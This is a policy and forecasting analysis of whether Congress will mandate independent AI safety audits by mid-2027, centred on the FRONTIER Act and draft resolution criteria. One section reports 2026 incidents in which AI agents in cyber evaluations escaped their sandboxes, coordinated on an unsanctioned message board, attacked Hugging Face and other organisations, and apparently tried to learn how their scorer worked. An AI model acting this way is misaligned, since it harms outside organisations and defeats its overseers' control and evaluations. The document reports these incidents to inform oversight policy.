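# Will the United States require independent AI safety audits by federal law before July 2027, and what would count?

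## The question and where matters stand in December 2026

An AI safety audit examines a developer's AI models, or the measures the developer takes to keep them safe. The audit is independent when an outside party conducts it. American companies that build the most advanced models test them before release, and some also invite outsiders to test them, but no federal law requires any company to do so. Several members of Congress want to change that. The question is whether the United States will enact, by 30 June 2027, a federal statute that requires AI models to undergo safety evaluations by parties independent of the developer.

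A federal law requiring audits would need a majority in both the House and the Senate, and then either the president's consent or enough votes to override his veto. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January. Donald Trump, a Republican who prefers voluntary commitments from the industry, remains president.

The answer depends on how the question is worded, because Congress could pass an AI safety law and still leave the answer in dispute. A law might require testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or it might only require private auditors to check that a company follows its own safety manual, without anyone testing the model. The second kind of law meets some definitions of a safety evaluation and fails others, so two forecasters who agree about everything Congress will do could still give different answers.

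A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the bills set the threshold by computing power. The main House bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An independent audit is an examination by a party that the developer does not own or control and whose pay does not depend on the findings. Self-attestation is a developer's own statement that it has tested its model or met a standard. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law; under "floor preemption" it overrides only the weaker state laws.

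Preemption of state rules comes up in almost every discussion of federal audits because much of the industry wants it from Congress. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued for a single national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year block on state rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Companies could accept a federal audit requirement as part of a deal for uniform rules, but the requirement could also fail because the two sides cannot agree on terms.

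### How a bill becomes law

A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. Most bills never leave committee. A committee that wants to advance a bill usually holds a hearing and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

The main House bill on AI safety shows how slowly such legislation can move. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft covered so many subjects, from classroom curriculum to cybersecurity, that as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House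 committees. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

The rules for the most powerful models, including the audit requirement, went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a running record of the bill, the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a first hearing in November. He said the bill could then rejoin the rest of the package in time for a floor vote in December. Only the rest of the package made quick progress over the summer, so that progress is of little use in forecasting an audit requirement.

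After a bill leaves committee, the majority party's leaders in each chamber largely decide whether it gets a floor vote. A simple majority passes a bill in either chamber, but ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes sixty of the hundred senators, so a united minority can usually prevent a final vote there. Both chambers must pass identical text. If their versions differ, members negotiate a common one and each chamber votes again.

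Congress can also enact a proposal as part of a larger bill that it feels bound to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers of both parties tried in November to attach limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence authorisation bill. An audit requirement that could not win floor time on its own might pass this way, but the members who negotiate the larger bill would still have to agree to it.

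Congress then sends the bill to the president, a step called presentment. He can sign it into law or veto it by sending it back with his objections. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber pass it again. If he does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law without his signature. But if Congress has adjourned by then and so cannot receive his objections, the bill dies. Most of what the federal government has done about AI audits so far has been through executive orders or agreements between the White House and groups of companies, which go through none of these steps.

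### What lapses on 3 January 2027

The 119th Congress ends its two-year term on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed by then lapses. If both chambers pass a bill before the deadline, the president can still sign it in the days that follow. A sponsor can reintroduce an old text on the first day of the new Congress, but the bill gets a new number and referral and must go through committee again. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless both chambers pass it in the next few weeks, and the eleven bills that cleared the Science Committee will lose that approval. Sponsors who try again will still have a text that lawyers have already worked over and the support of members who have publicly committed themselves.

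That leaves two periods in which a qualifying law could pass. The first is the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and 3 January when the outgoing Congress can still legislate. Wiblin wrote in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that, from what he was hearing in Washington, preemption of state AI laws was "basically off the table" in those weeks. His account is second-hand, and Wiblin, a podcast host, openly argues for stricter rules. If he is right, the original FRONTIER Act has little chance this year, because it would bar new state rules on the subjects it covers. The second period runs from January to the end of June, and a bill would have to go from introduction to presentment in those just under six months.

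### The incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a model that can run programs and send requests over a network, whereas a simple chatbot only writes replies. Developers measure how well their agents can hack by having them attack practice targets in a closed test environment. During 2026, agents in such tests broke into real systems outside the test environment.

The best documented case is the attack of 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,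 reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was involved as well as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). By November, Random Lengths News had reported dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*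 (2026). It did not list them, so the number is best treated as approximate.

Congress reacted quickly. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called for a markup in September and for new language on containment, meaning rules to keep models inside their test environments. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) linked both requests to the Hugging Face attack. Trahan said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "Congress needs to act before the next major incident." In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Lau and colleagues, its members plan to help write AI bills, investigate AI malfunctions, and report the causes to Congress.

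Legislative work was already under way before the incidents. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents were also only one reason for the attention that followed. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but the wording combines two subjects, and a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no view on safety audits. The incidents more clearly affected what the proposals cover. The agents did their damage during the developers' own tests, so a rule that applies only when a product goes on sale could have missed them. Some newer proposals cover earlier stages. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended in November that companies undergo independent testing through training, development and deployment,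 and a House draft published around the same time would have government evaluators test models before a company deploys them even internally.

### The position in early December

No federal law requires an independent audit of an AI developer or its models. Tam, a lawyer, notes in *United States* that several bipartisan proposals in Congress would introduce such a requirement, but none has become law. The administration has relied on voluntary arrangements. Shortly before the House draft appeared in June, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord that includes outside audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'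 safety commitments*, described the arrangement as self-regulatory. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The largest American developers may therefore have outside auditors before the new Congress sits. This could make a statute easier to pass, since it would require what the companies already do, or it could help opponents argue that a statute is unnecessary.

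In Congress, the FRONTIER Act remains the bill with the longest record. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and would require independent audits of the largest developers. But Trahan is rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills, the revised FRONTIER Act and two more recent ones. They write that only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, currently has support from both parties. Republican sponsorship has shrunk as the bills have become stricter, which makes passage harder under a divided government. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), listed continuous independent evaluation of frontier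 models among the leading proposals but found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final bill.

The states have gone further. Illinois has passed a law requiring annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of whether developers comply with their safety frameworks. California has passed laws that organise the business of AI auditing, and when its legislature returns on 7 December it will have recommendations before it to make independent testing compulsory. Nat Purser directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. She told the Associated Press that state laws and public engagement had made her more optimistic about federal regulation than she was a year ago, and that she sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". Her institute wants that outcome, but each new state law does give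 companies that dislike a patchwork of rules another reason to seek a federal law.

Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January, but they will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto on their own. Wiblin, who favours regulation, concedes that the votes for an override "aren't quite there yet". The new majority has also not settled who would handle an AI bill. Lau and colleagues summarise press reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the New York Democrat set to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, and that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. Senators are also undecided about creating a new committee. Every bill that lapses on 3 January will need a committee before it can move again, and an argument over jurisdiction would use up some of the six months before July.

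## What would count as a qualifying law

A law qualifies if it passes six tests: it is a federal statute, it becomes law by 30 June 2027, it imposes a duty, the duty applies to AI developers or their models, its purpose is safety, and the evaluator is independent of the developer. The tests do not specify how much the evaluator must examine.

### The six tests

The requirement counts only if Congress writes it into a statute. A clause in the annual defence authorisation act would count, because it would bind companies as firmly as a standalone act. An executive order would not, however strict, because a president can issue one without Congress and a successor can revoke it. State laws, voluntary accords and regulations issued under older statutes don't count either. Trump's June order on frontier models and the House draft came out in the same week, as IAPP's *A view from DC* noted, but only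 the draft could have led to a Yes. Some forecasting questions use different criteria. The one behind Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) covers any federal "law, regulation, or executive order" mandating safety checks, so a president could bring about a Yes without Congress.

The bill must become law by the deadline, but the audit requirement may take effect later. A law signed in May 2027 would count even if its first audits were due in 2029. A bill that both chambers had approved would not count if the president were still considering it at the end of 30 June 2027. Enactment can come through the president's signature, a veto override, or ten days of presidential inaction while Congress is in session. Some published rules don't clearly cover all three. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that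 substantively regulates...* lists signature and override but omits inaction. Polymarket's rule, which ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* reproduces, covers a bill "signed into federal law", so it is unclear whether an override would count. These gaps could matter under a president who prefers voluntary commitments and might not sign the bill.

A law qualifies only if a company that skips the audit is breaking the law. A clause stating that a developer "shall retain" an outside auditor meets this requirement. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Before 1 January 2029, will either the U.S. or UK enact a...* concerns a tax break for companies whose models pass an independent security audit. That tax break would not qualify, because a company that declines the audit misses out on the money but breaks no law. Protection from lawsuits for developers that volunteer for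 an audit fails for the same reason.

The requirement must also apply to the companies that build AI or to the models themselves. A law that covers only three or four of the largest developers would count. Laws that require hospitals to check the diagnostic software they buy, or federal agencies to test their own chatbots, would not count.

A qualifying law must require audits whose purpose is safety. Mantic's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* reproduces a usable definition from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The definition covers requirements meant to prevent material harm from a system's general capabilities or from its misuse. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent fit that definition, but an audit of whether a developer paid for its training data does not.

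Finally, the evaluator has to be independent of the developer. An accounting firm, a testing nonprofit or a government laboratory can qualify, but the developer's own safety team and subsidiaries cannot.

### From disclosure to safety evaluation

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. Congress could respond in several ways, only some of which would involve an independent evaluator.

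The weakest option is disclosure, in which the developer publishes its policy and perhaps its test results, and nobody has to check either. Self-attestation is slightly stronger because the company formally vouches for its own tests and may face a penalty for lying, but the people vouching still work for the company that wants to sell the model.

A third kind of clause requires the developer to disclose whether an outside party helped assess the model, and is easy to misread as an audit mandate. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, transparency reports must state the extent to which the developer used a third party, according to the bill text that Trahan's office published. A developer that used nobody could comply with that clause by writing "none". A news summary might still describe the clause as covering "third-party assessment", so anyone settling the question has to read the statute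 itself.

A compliance audit does require an outsider. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its frontier AI framework, its written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. In the example, the auditor would check whether the company ran the biological tests it had promised and whether the safeguards were on at release. The auditor would not have to assess whether the tests were any good, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

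A safety evaluation examines what the model can do, or whether the safeguards keep the risk acceptable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) similarly separates compliance reviews, which establish whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which establish whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. The paper uses "review" for checks against rules that a company sets itself and "audit" for more formal examinations, typically against legal obligations. Once a statute requires a developer to follow its own framework, checking whether it does so is also an audit in this sense.

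Compliance audits vary a good deal in depth. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, one of the four big accounting firms reviews public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. Their most thorough version adds specialists, codebases, monitoring systems and staff interviews, and repeats every year. Something close to the minimal version could satisfy a statute that requires only "an independent audit of compliance". A compliance audit may still change behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit, and an outsider may find lapses that the company has overlooked. If the framework promises outside testing of models, the auditor will also notice when that testing did not happen, though the company can usually rewrite the promise.

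Under the June draft of the House package, the same licensed private assessors would have verified that developers obeyed the law and judged whether their frameworks and risk controls were adequate, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Whether a law qualifies therefore depends on the finding it requires the assessor to make, more than on the clause's label.

### What auditors examine and the access they need

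Much of the recent thinking about AI audits comes from Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of frontier models. That month he and several dozen co-authors published the most detailed account so far of what such an audit would involve. Some of them work at METR and Apollo Research, which test models and could conduct audits, so the group has an interest in demand for audits.

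*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as verification and evaluation by an auditor with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation means measuring the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. By that definition, a pure compliance audit or a laboratory test of one model is only part of an audit.

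Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions about safety. A narrower audit can miss serious dangers even if its findings are accurate. A developer's public chatbot may pass every test while an internal research model with wider permissions goes unexamined. Engineers may relax a filter or connect a new tool the week after the auditor leaves. Thieves who copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the safeguards the auditor approved.

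In an April interview for *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage 2026), Brundage also argued that audits should focus on the organisation instead of the individual model. That focus fits awkwardly with a question about safety evaluations "of AI models". The audit that specialists most want might include a good deal of model testing, but a statute could adopt their organisational focus and leave the testing out.

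What an auditor can find depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access lets the auditor examine the whole model. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
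|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, safety documentation, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any area | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment |
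| 4, very high | Continuous | As level 3, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In January they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. A law does not have to require any particular level to qualify. A statute that required a three-week test over a network connection would qualify, although its auditors would have to accept much of what the company told them without verifying it.

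Giving auditors deep access carries risks for the company. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, a cloud-company insider found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access a bank's customer data. Bills therefore tend to let developers set security rules, such as requiring auditors to work on company premises or limiting the notes they can take. A law can allow reasonable security rules and still qualify, but not if it lets the developer refuse access altogether, because the evaluation would then depend on the developer's consent.

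### What independence requires

To count as independent, an auditor must at least be free of the developer's ownership and control, and its pay must not depend on the audit's result. For its compliance audit, the FRONTIER Act would also bar the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, though the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. A bill in the New York State Senate has a looser definition, under which a verifier is anyone, other than an affiliate, whom the developer engages to check compliance with its framework.

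Brundage and colleagues think payment rules like these are necessary but not sufficient. An auditor whose fee is fixed may still fear losing next year's contract if its report is harsh. They point to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, to show what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Under rules in other fields, a client counts as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that those figures would work for AI, because there are so few frontier companies to audit. They also favour waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and they want payment models in which the audited company does not pay its auditor directly.

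The definition of a qualifying law should use the minimum rather than all of this, because financial auditors are paid by the companies they audit and people still call their work an independent audit. As one allowance, a statute that requires an outside evaluator but doesn't address fees should still pass unless it permits payment by result. The minimum excludes a company's internal audit department, even one separate from the product teams, as Brundage and colleagues do. A law that required rival developers to assess each other's systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, would technically pass, because neither company owns the other.

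### The strict and broad readings

On the strict reading, a law qualifies only if it requires an independent safety evaluation of models or their safeguards. On the broad reading, a law also qualifies if it requires an independent audit of whether an AI developer complies with its safety framework.

The strict reading better fits the words "safety evaluations of AI models." It is also close to an older Metaculus question, *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems...*, which asks whether accredited bodies will have to examine the systems themselves. The broad reading matches ordinary usage. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the Illinois law requires only compliance audits, yet people commonly call it an AI safety audit law. Any law that meets the strict reading also meets the broad one, so a forecaster's probability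 for the broad reading must be at least as high.

The strict reading does not require hands-on testing of a model, though a still narrower reading would. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that decide whether the largest developers' risk controls are adequate. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes their task as assessing whether a developer's framework would be adequate if the developer followed it properly. An IVO might reach much of that judgement from documents, but the assessment still counts as a safety evaluation because the IVO must decide whether the safeguards keep risk at an acceptable level.

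The bill as introduced would therefore qualify on both readings. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the yearly compliance audit and the IVO assessment as separate requirements, and the IVO assessment applies to fewer companies. If negotiators kept the audit and dropped the IVOs, the law would qualify only on the broad reading. A similar cut happened in New York. The legislature passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was dropped after months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence, according to NYU Stern's centre.

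### Hard cases

The verdicts below assume that the law passes every test the case does not put in doubt and, except where noted, that it requires a safety evaluation.

| Case | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit only | No | Yes |
| Compulsory testing by a government agency | Yes | Yes |
| A duty that takes effect after the agency writes rules | Yes | Yes |
| A power to require evaluations if the agency chooses | No | No |
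| A duty on federal contractors only | No | No |
| Audit for political bias | No | No |
| Independent tests of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm in children | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit of whether a developer follows its own child-safety framework | No | Yes |
| Pilot programme for volunteers | No | No |
| Compulsory pilot programme | Yes | Yes |
| A law that a court later blocks | Yes | Yes |

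Government testing would count because an agency is independent of the developer. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, but they also note that British and American government testers have found problems that developers fixed before release. The law must require developers to submit their models, so a law that only told an agency to test whatever companies offer would not count. The agency does not need the power to block a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examined a proposal for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute doubted that the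 requirement would have real force unless CAISI had enough staff. Such a law would still qualify because developers would have to submit their models for testing.

Laws that depend on later agency rules are harder to classify. Congress often creates a duty and leaves the details to an agency, which can take years to write them. Four years after the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 passed, the government still had not settled the definition of an incident that companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A statute that orders the agency to write the rules and orders developers to comply should count from the day it becomes law. A statute that only allows the agency to require evaluations should not count, because it leaves the decision to the agency. The FRONTIER Act's IVO assessment narrowly qualifies. The duty begins a year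 after the government licenses the first IVO with room for a client, and a slow or hostile administration could delay that licence for a long time. The Act's compliance audit has its own date, which does not depend on a licence.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements in their purchasing rules, with especially strong ones for health and defence. This would put considerable pressure on developers that want federal customers, but they could still avoid the audit by giving up the contract. A law that covered only contractors would therefore be an incentive, like the tax break, and should not count.

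An audit of whether a model favours one party is about fairness or accuracy, so it does not meet the safety requirement. Injury to a child is a safety matter, and Brundage and colleagues include emotional dependence on AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks that auditors should cover. An independent test of a model for those harms should therefore count on both readings. An audit of a website's age checks should not count, because it examines neither a model nor its safeguards. A child-safety law could therefore resolve the question Yes even if it did not address weapons or rogue agents. A question writer who cares only about catastrophic risk should say so in the rules.

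A pilot programme qualifies if at least one developer must take part, even if the programme is small and ends after two years. A court ruling does not change the answer, because Congress has still enacted the law even if a judge blocks its enforcement. Whether audits actually take place is a separate question that needs a later deadline.

### Model resolution criteria

The following wording applies these choices to a question that opens in December 2026.

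1. The answer is Yes if a federal bill or joint resolution becomes law after the question opens and by 11:59 pm Washington time on 30 June 2027, and if it requires at least one AI developer to undergo a qualifying evaluation, or at least one of its AI models to undergo one.
2. A measure becomes law when the president signs it, when he takes no action for ten days (Sundays excepted) while Congress is in session, or when two-thirds of those voting in each chamber override his veto. A provision inside a larger act counts.
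3. On the strict reading, a qualifying evaluation examines what an AI model can do, or whether the safeguards on it keep the risk of harm to people or property acceptable. On the broad reading, an audit of whether the developer follows its own safety framework also qualifies.
4. The evaluator may be a private organisation or a government agency. The developer may not own or control it, and the law may not allow its pay to depend on its findings. The developer may choose and pay the evaluator.
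5. The law must make the evaluation compulsory. Tax breaks, liability protection, conditions on federal contracts, voluntary pilots and duties to disclose whether an evaluation took place do not count.
6. The duty may start after the deadline or wait for rules that the law orders an agency to write. A law that leaves the agency free to decide whether to require evaluations does not count.
7. Later repeal, expiry or a court order against enforcement does not change a Yes.
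8. Congress.gov, the Library of Congress's public record of legislation, settles whether and when a measure became law. The text of the law settles what it requires. The date of enactment decides the matter, even if the website shows it some days late.

The prediction market Kalshi also relies on Congress.gov in *AILEGISLATION*, its contract on AI laws, but the restrictions listed in that contract do not include a duty to be audited.

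Under these rules, a bill that Congress passes in June and the president signs on 1 July counts as a No. If the president neither signs nor vetoes a bill while Congress remains in session, the result could depend on when he received it. A bill that reached him on 17 June 2027 would become law before the deadline. If it reached him on 21 June, the ten days he has to act would run into July.

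## What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require a yearly compliance audit of every large developer and an ongoing IVO assessment of the very largest. The compliance audit becomes mandatory a year after enactment, regardless of what the Commerce Department does. The IVO assessment depends on a licence from the department, and the bill sets no deadline for issuing the first licence.

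### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Under that draft, licensed IVOs would have reviewed both compliance and adequacy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft text, calls this combined review an "audit and assessment". The single regime would have applied to any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have issued the licences, and the draft authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) explained that the sponsors chose private assessors because they expected them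 to be more agile than a federal regulator and able to draw on the same kinds of technology as the developers.

The sponsors spent the next seven weeks reworking the parts of the draft that concern the Commerce Department, according to a release archived by Capitol Releases. The bill they introduced on 23 July separates the compliance audit from the judgement of adequacy. Under the June draft, even a compliance check needed a licensed IVO, so no audit could have started until the government issued a licence. The July bill lets any competent and independent third party do the compliance audit, which makes it much harder for a reluctant administration to stall the audits.

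The revision also made the bill's licensing system more fragile. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would take over licensing from CAISI. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, so filling the post would not have to wait for Senate confirmation. But the July bill has no funding comparable to the June draft's $100 million a year. The Under Secretary could charge large developers fees to cover the cost of a public register of those companies, but the money for licensing IVOs would have to come from the ordinary budget.

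### Which developers the bill covers

The July bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. The first tier depends only on computing power, while the other two also depend on revenue and AI spending. The bill measures both amounts over the previous 36 months and includes those of the developer's affiliates. The table follows the bill text on LegiScan.

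| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department |
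| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Undergo ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

A developer must meet both financial thresholds to reach a higher tier. A start-up that had spent $3 billion of investors' money on training but earned only $20 million would stay in the lowest tier and would not need an audit. A company with huge revenue from other businesses would not face an audit unless it had also spent a billion dollars on AI. The June draft looked only at revenue in the previous calendar year. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, defended the change, saying that a test based on AI investment would confine the rules to "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced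 AI*, 2026).

The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds by regulation but may not lower them. Raising them is meant to keep the Act from covering more and more companies as computing gets cheaper. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the Act to cover them. An administration could also raise the thresholds to reduce the number of companies that need an audit. It would have to justify the new level as the one best suited to cover the developers that present catastrophic risk, and the change could not take effect for at least 180 days.

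The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The June draft did not list cyber weapons. A third-party examination for lesser harms, such as biased hiring decisions, would fall outside both audit duties unless the developer's framework covered those harms.

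### The yearly compliance audit

The compliance audit in section 4(c) depends on the developer's own frontier AI framework. Each large developer must publish one within a year of enactment and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, what level of capability the developer treats as dangerous, how it tests for that level, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. If those requirements were late, developers would have more freedom over what their frameworks contain but would still have to publish one within the year.

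By the same date, and every year after that, the developer must retain an auditor. A company that first becomes a large developer after the Act passes has at least 90 days to comply. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, so an accounting firm that has used outside specialists could qualify. The auditor must also have no financial ties to the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the audit's result.

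The auditor is entitled to timely access to all the records, staff, systems and other information it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may set security rules for this access. The auditor then gives the developer a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework. The report must describe any material departure from the framework and the reasons for it, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and explain the auditor's methods. A lead auditor must sign the report.

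Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must justify the redactions. It must also give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The Attorney General, who would bring most penalty cases, has a right only to the redacted version of this report, which might make it harder to build a case from an auditor's findings.

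The bill would make a company's framework legally binding, so an audit finding that the company skipped tests it had promised would be evidence that it broke federal law. The company could later weaken those promises, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change and could not go below the Under Secretary's minimum requirements once those existed.

Section 4(c) is enough to make the Act a qualifying law on the broad reading, but not on the strict one. The assessment of internal controls does not change that, because it concerns whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. An auditor could approve those arrangements even if the company's model was dangerous.

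One clause in section 4(a) could support an argument that large developers also need an independent safety evaluation. The framework must include information on how the developer carries out a list of activities, one of which is "utilizing a third party" to assess the risk of crossing its danger thresholds and the effectiveness of its safeguards. A company arguably cannot describe how it does this without doing it. The better interpretation is that the clause requires only disclosure, because the sponsors wrote "shall retain" where they wanted to compel a company to hire an outsider, and they did not do so here. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements might make outside testing compulsory, but that would not change what the statute itself requires.

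### Assessment by a licensed organisation

Section 5 goes further by requiring an IVO to judge whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This standard sets no fixed limit on risk. Two competent IVOs could agree on the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon but reach different verdicts because one expects more medical or economic benefit. The duty still satisfies the strict reading, even though the standard is so flexible.

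To become an IVO, an organisation must first submit a plan to the Under Secretary that sets out its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrections, and who would do the work. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The bill does not require an IVO to run its own tests on a model, but a plan without any tests would be hard to approve because it must include benchmarks. An IVO may subcontract parts of its work to specialists.

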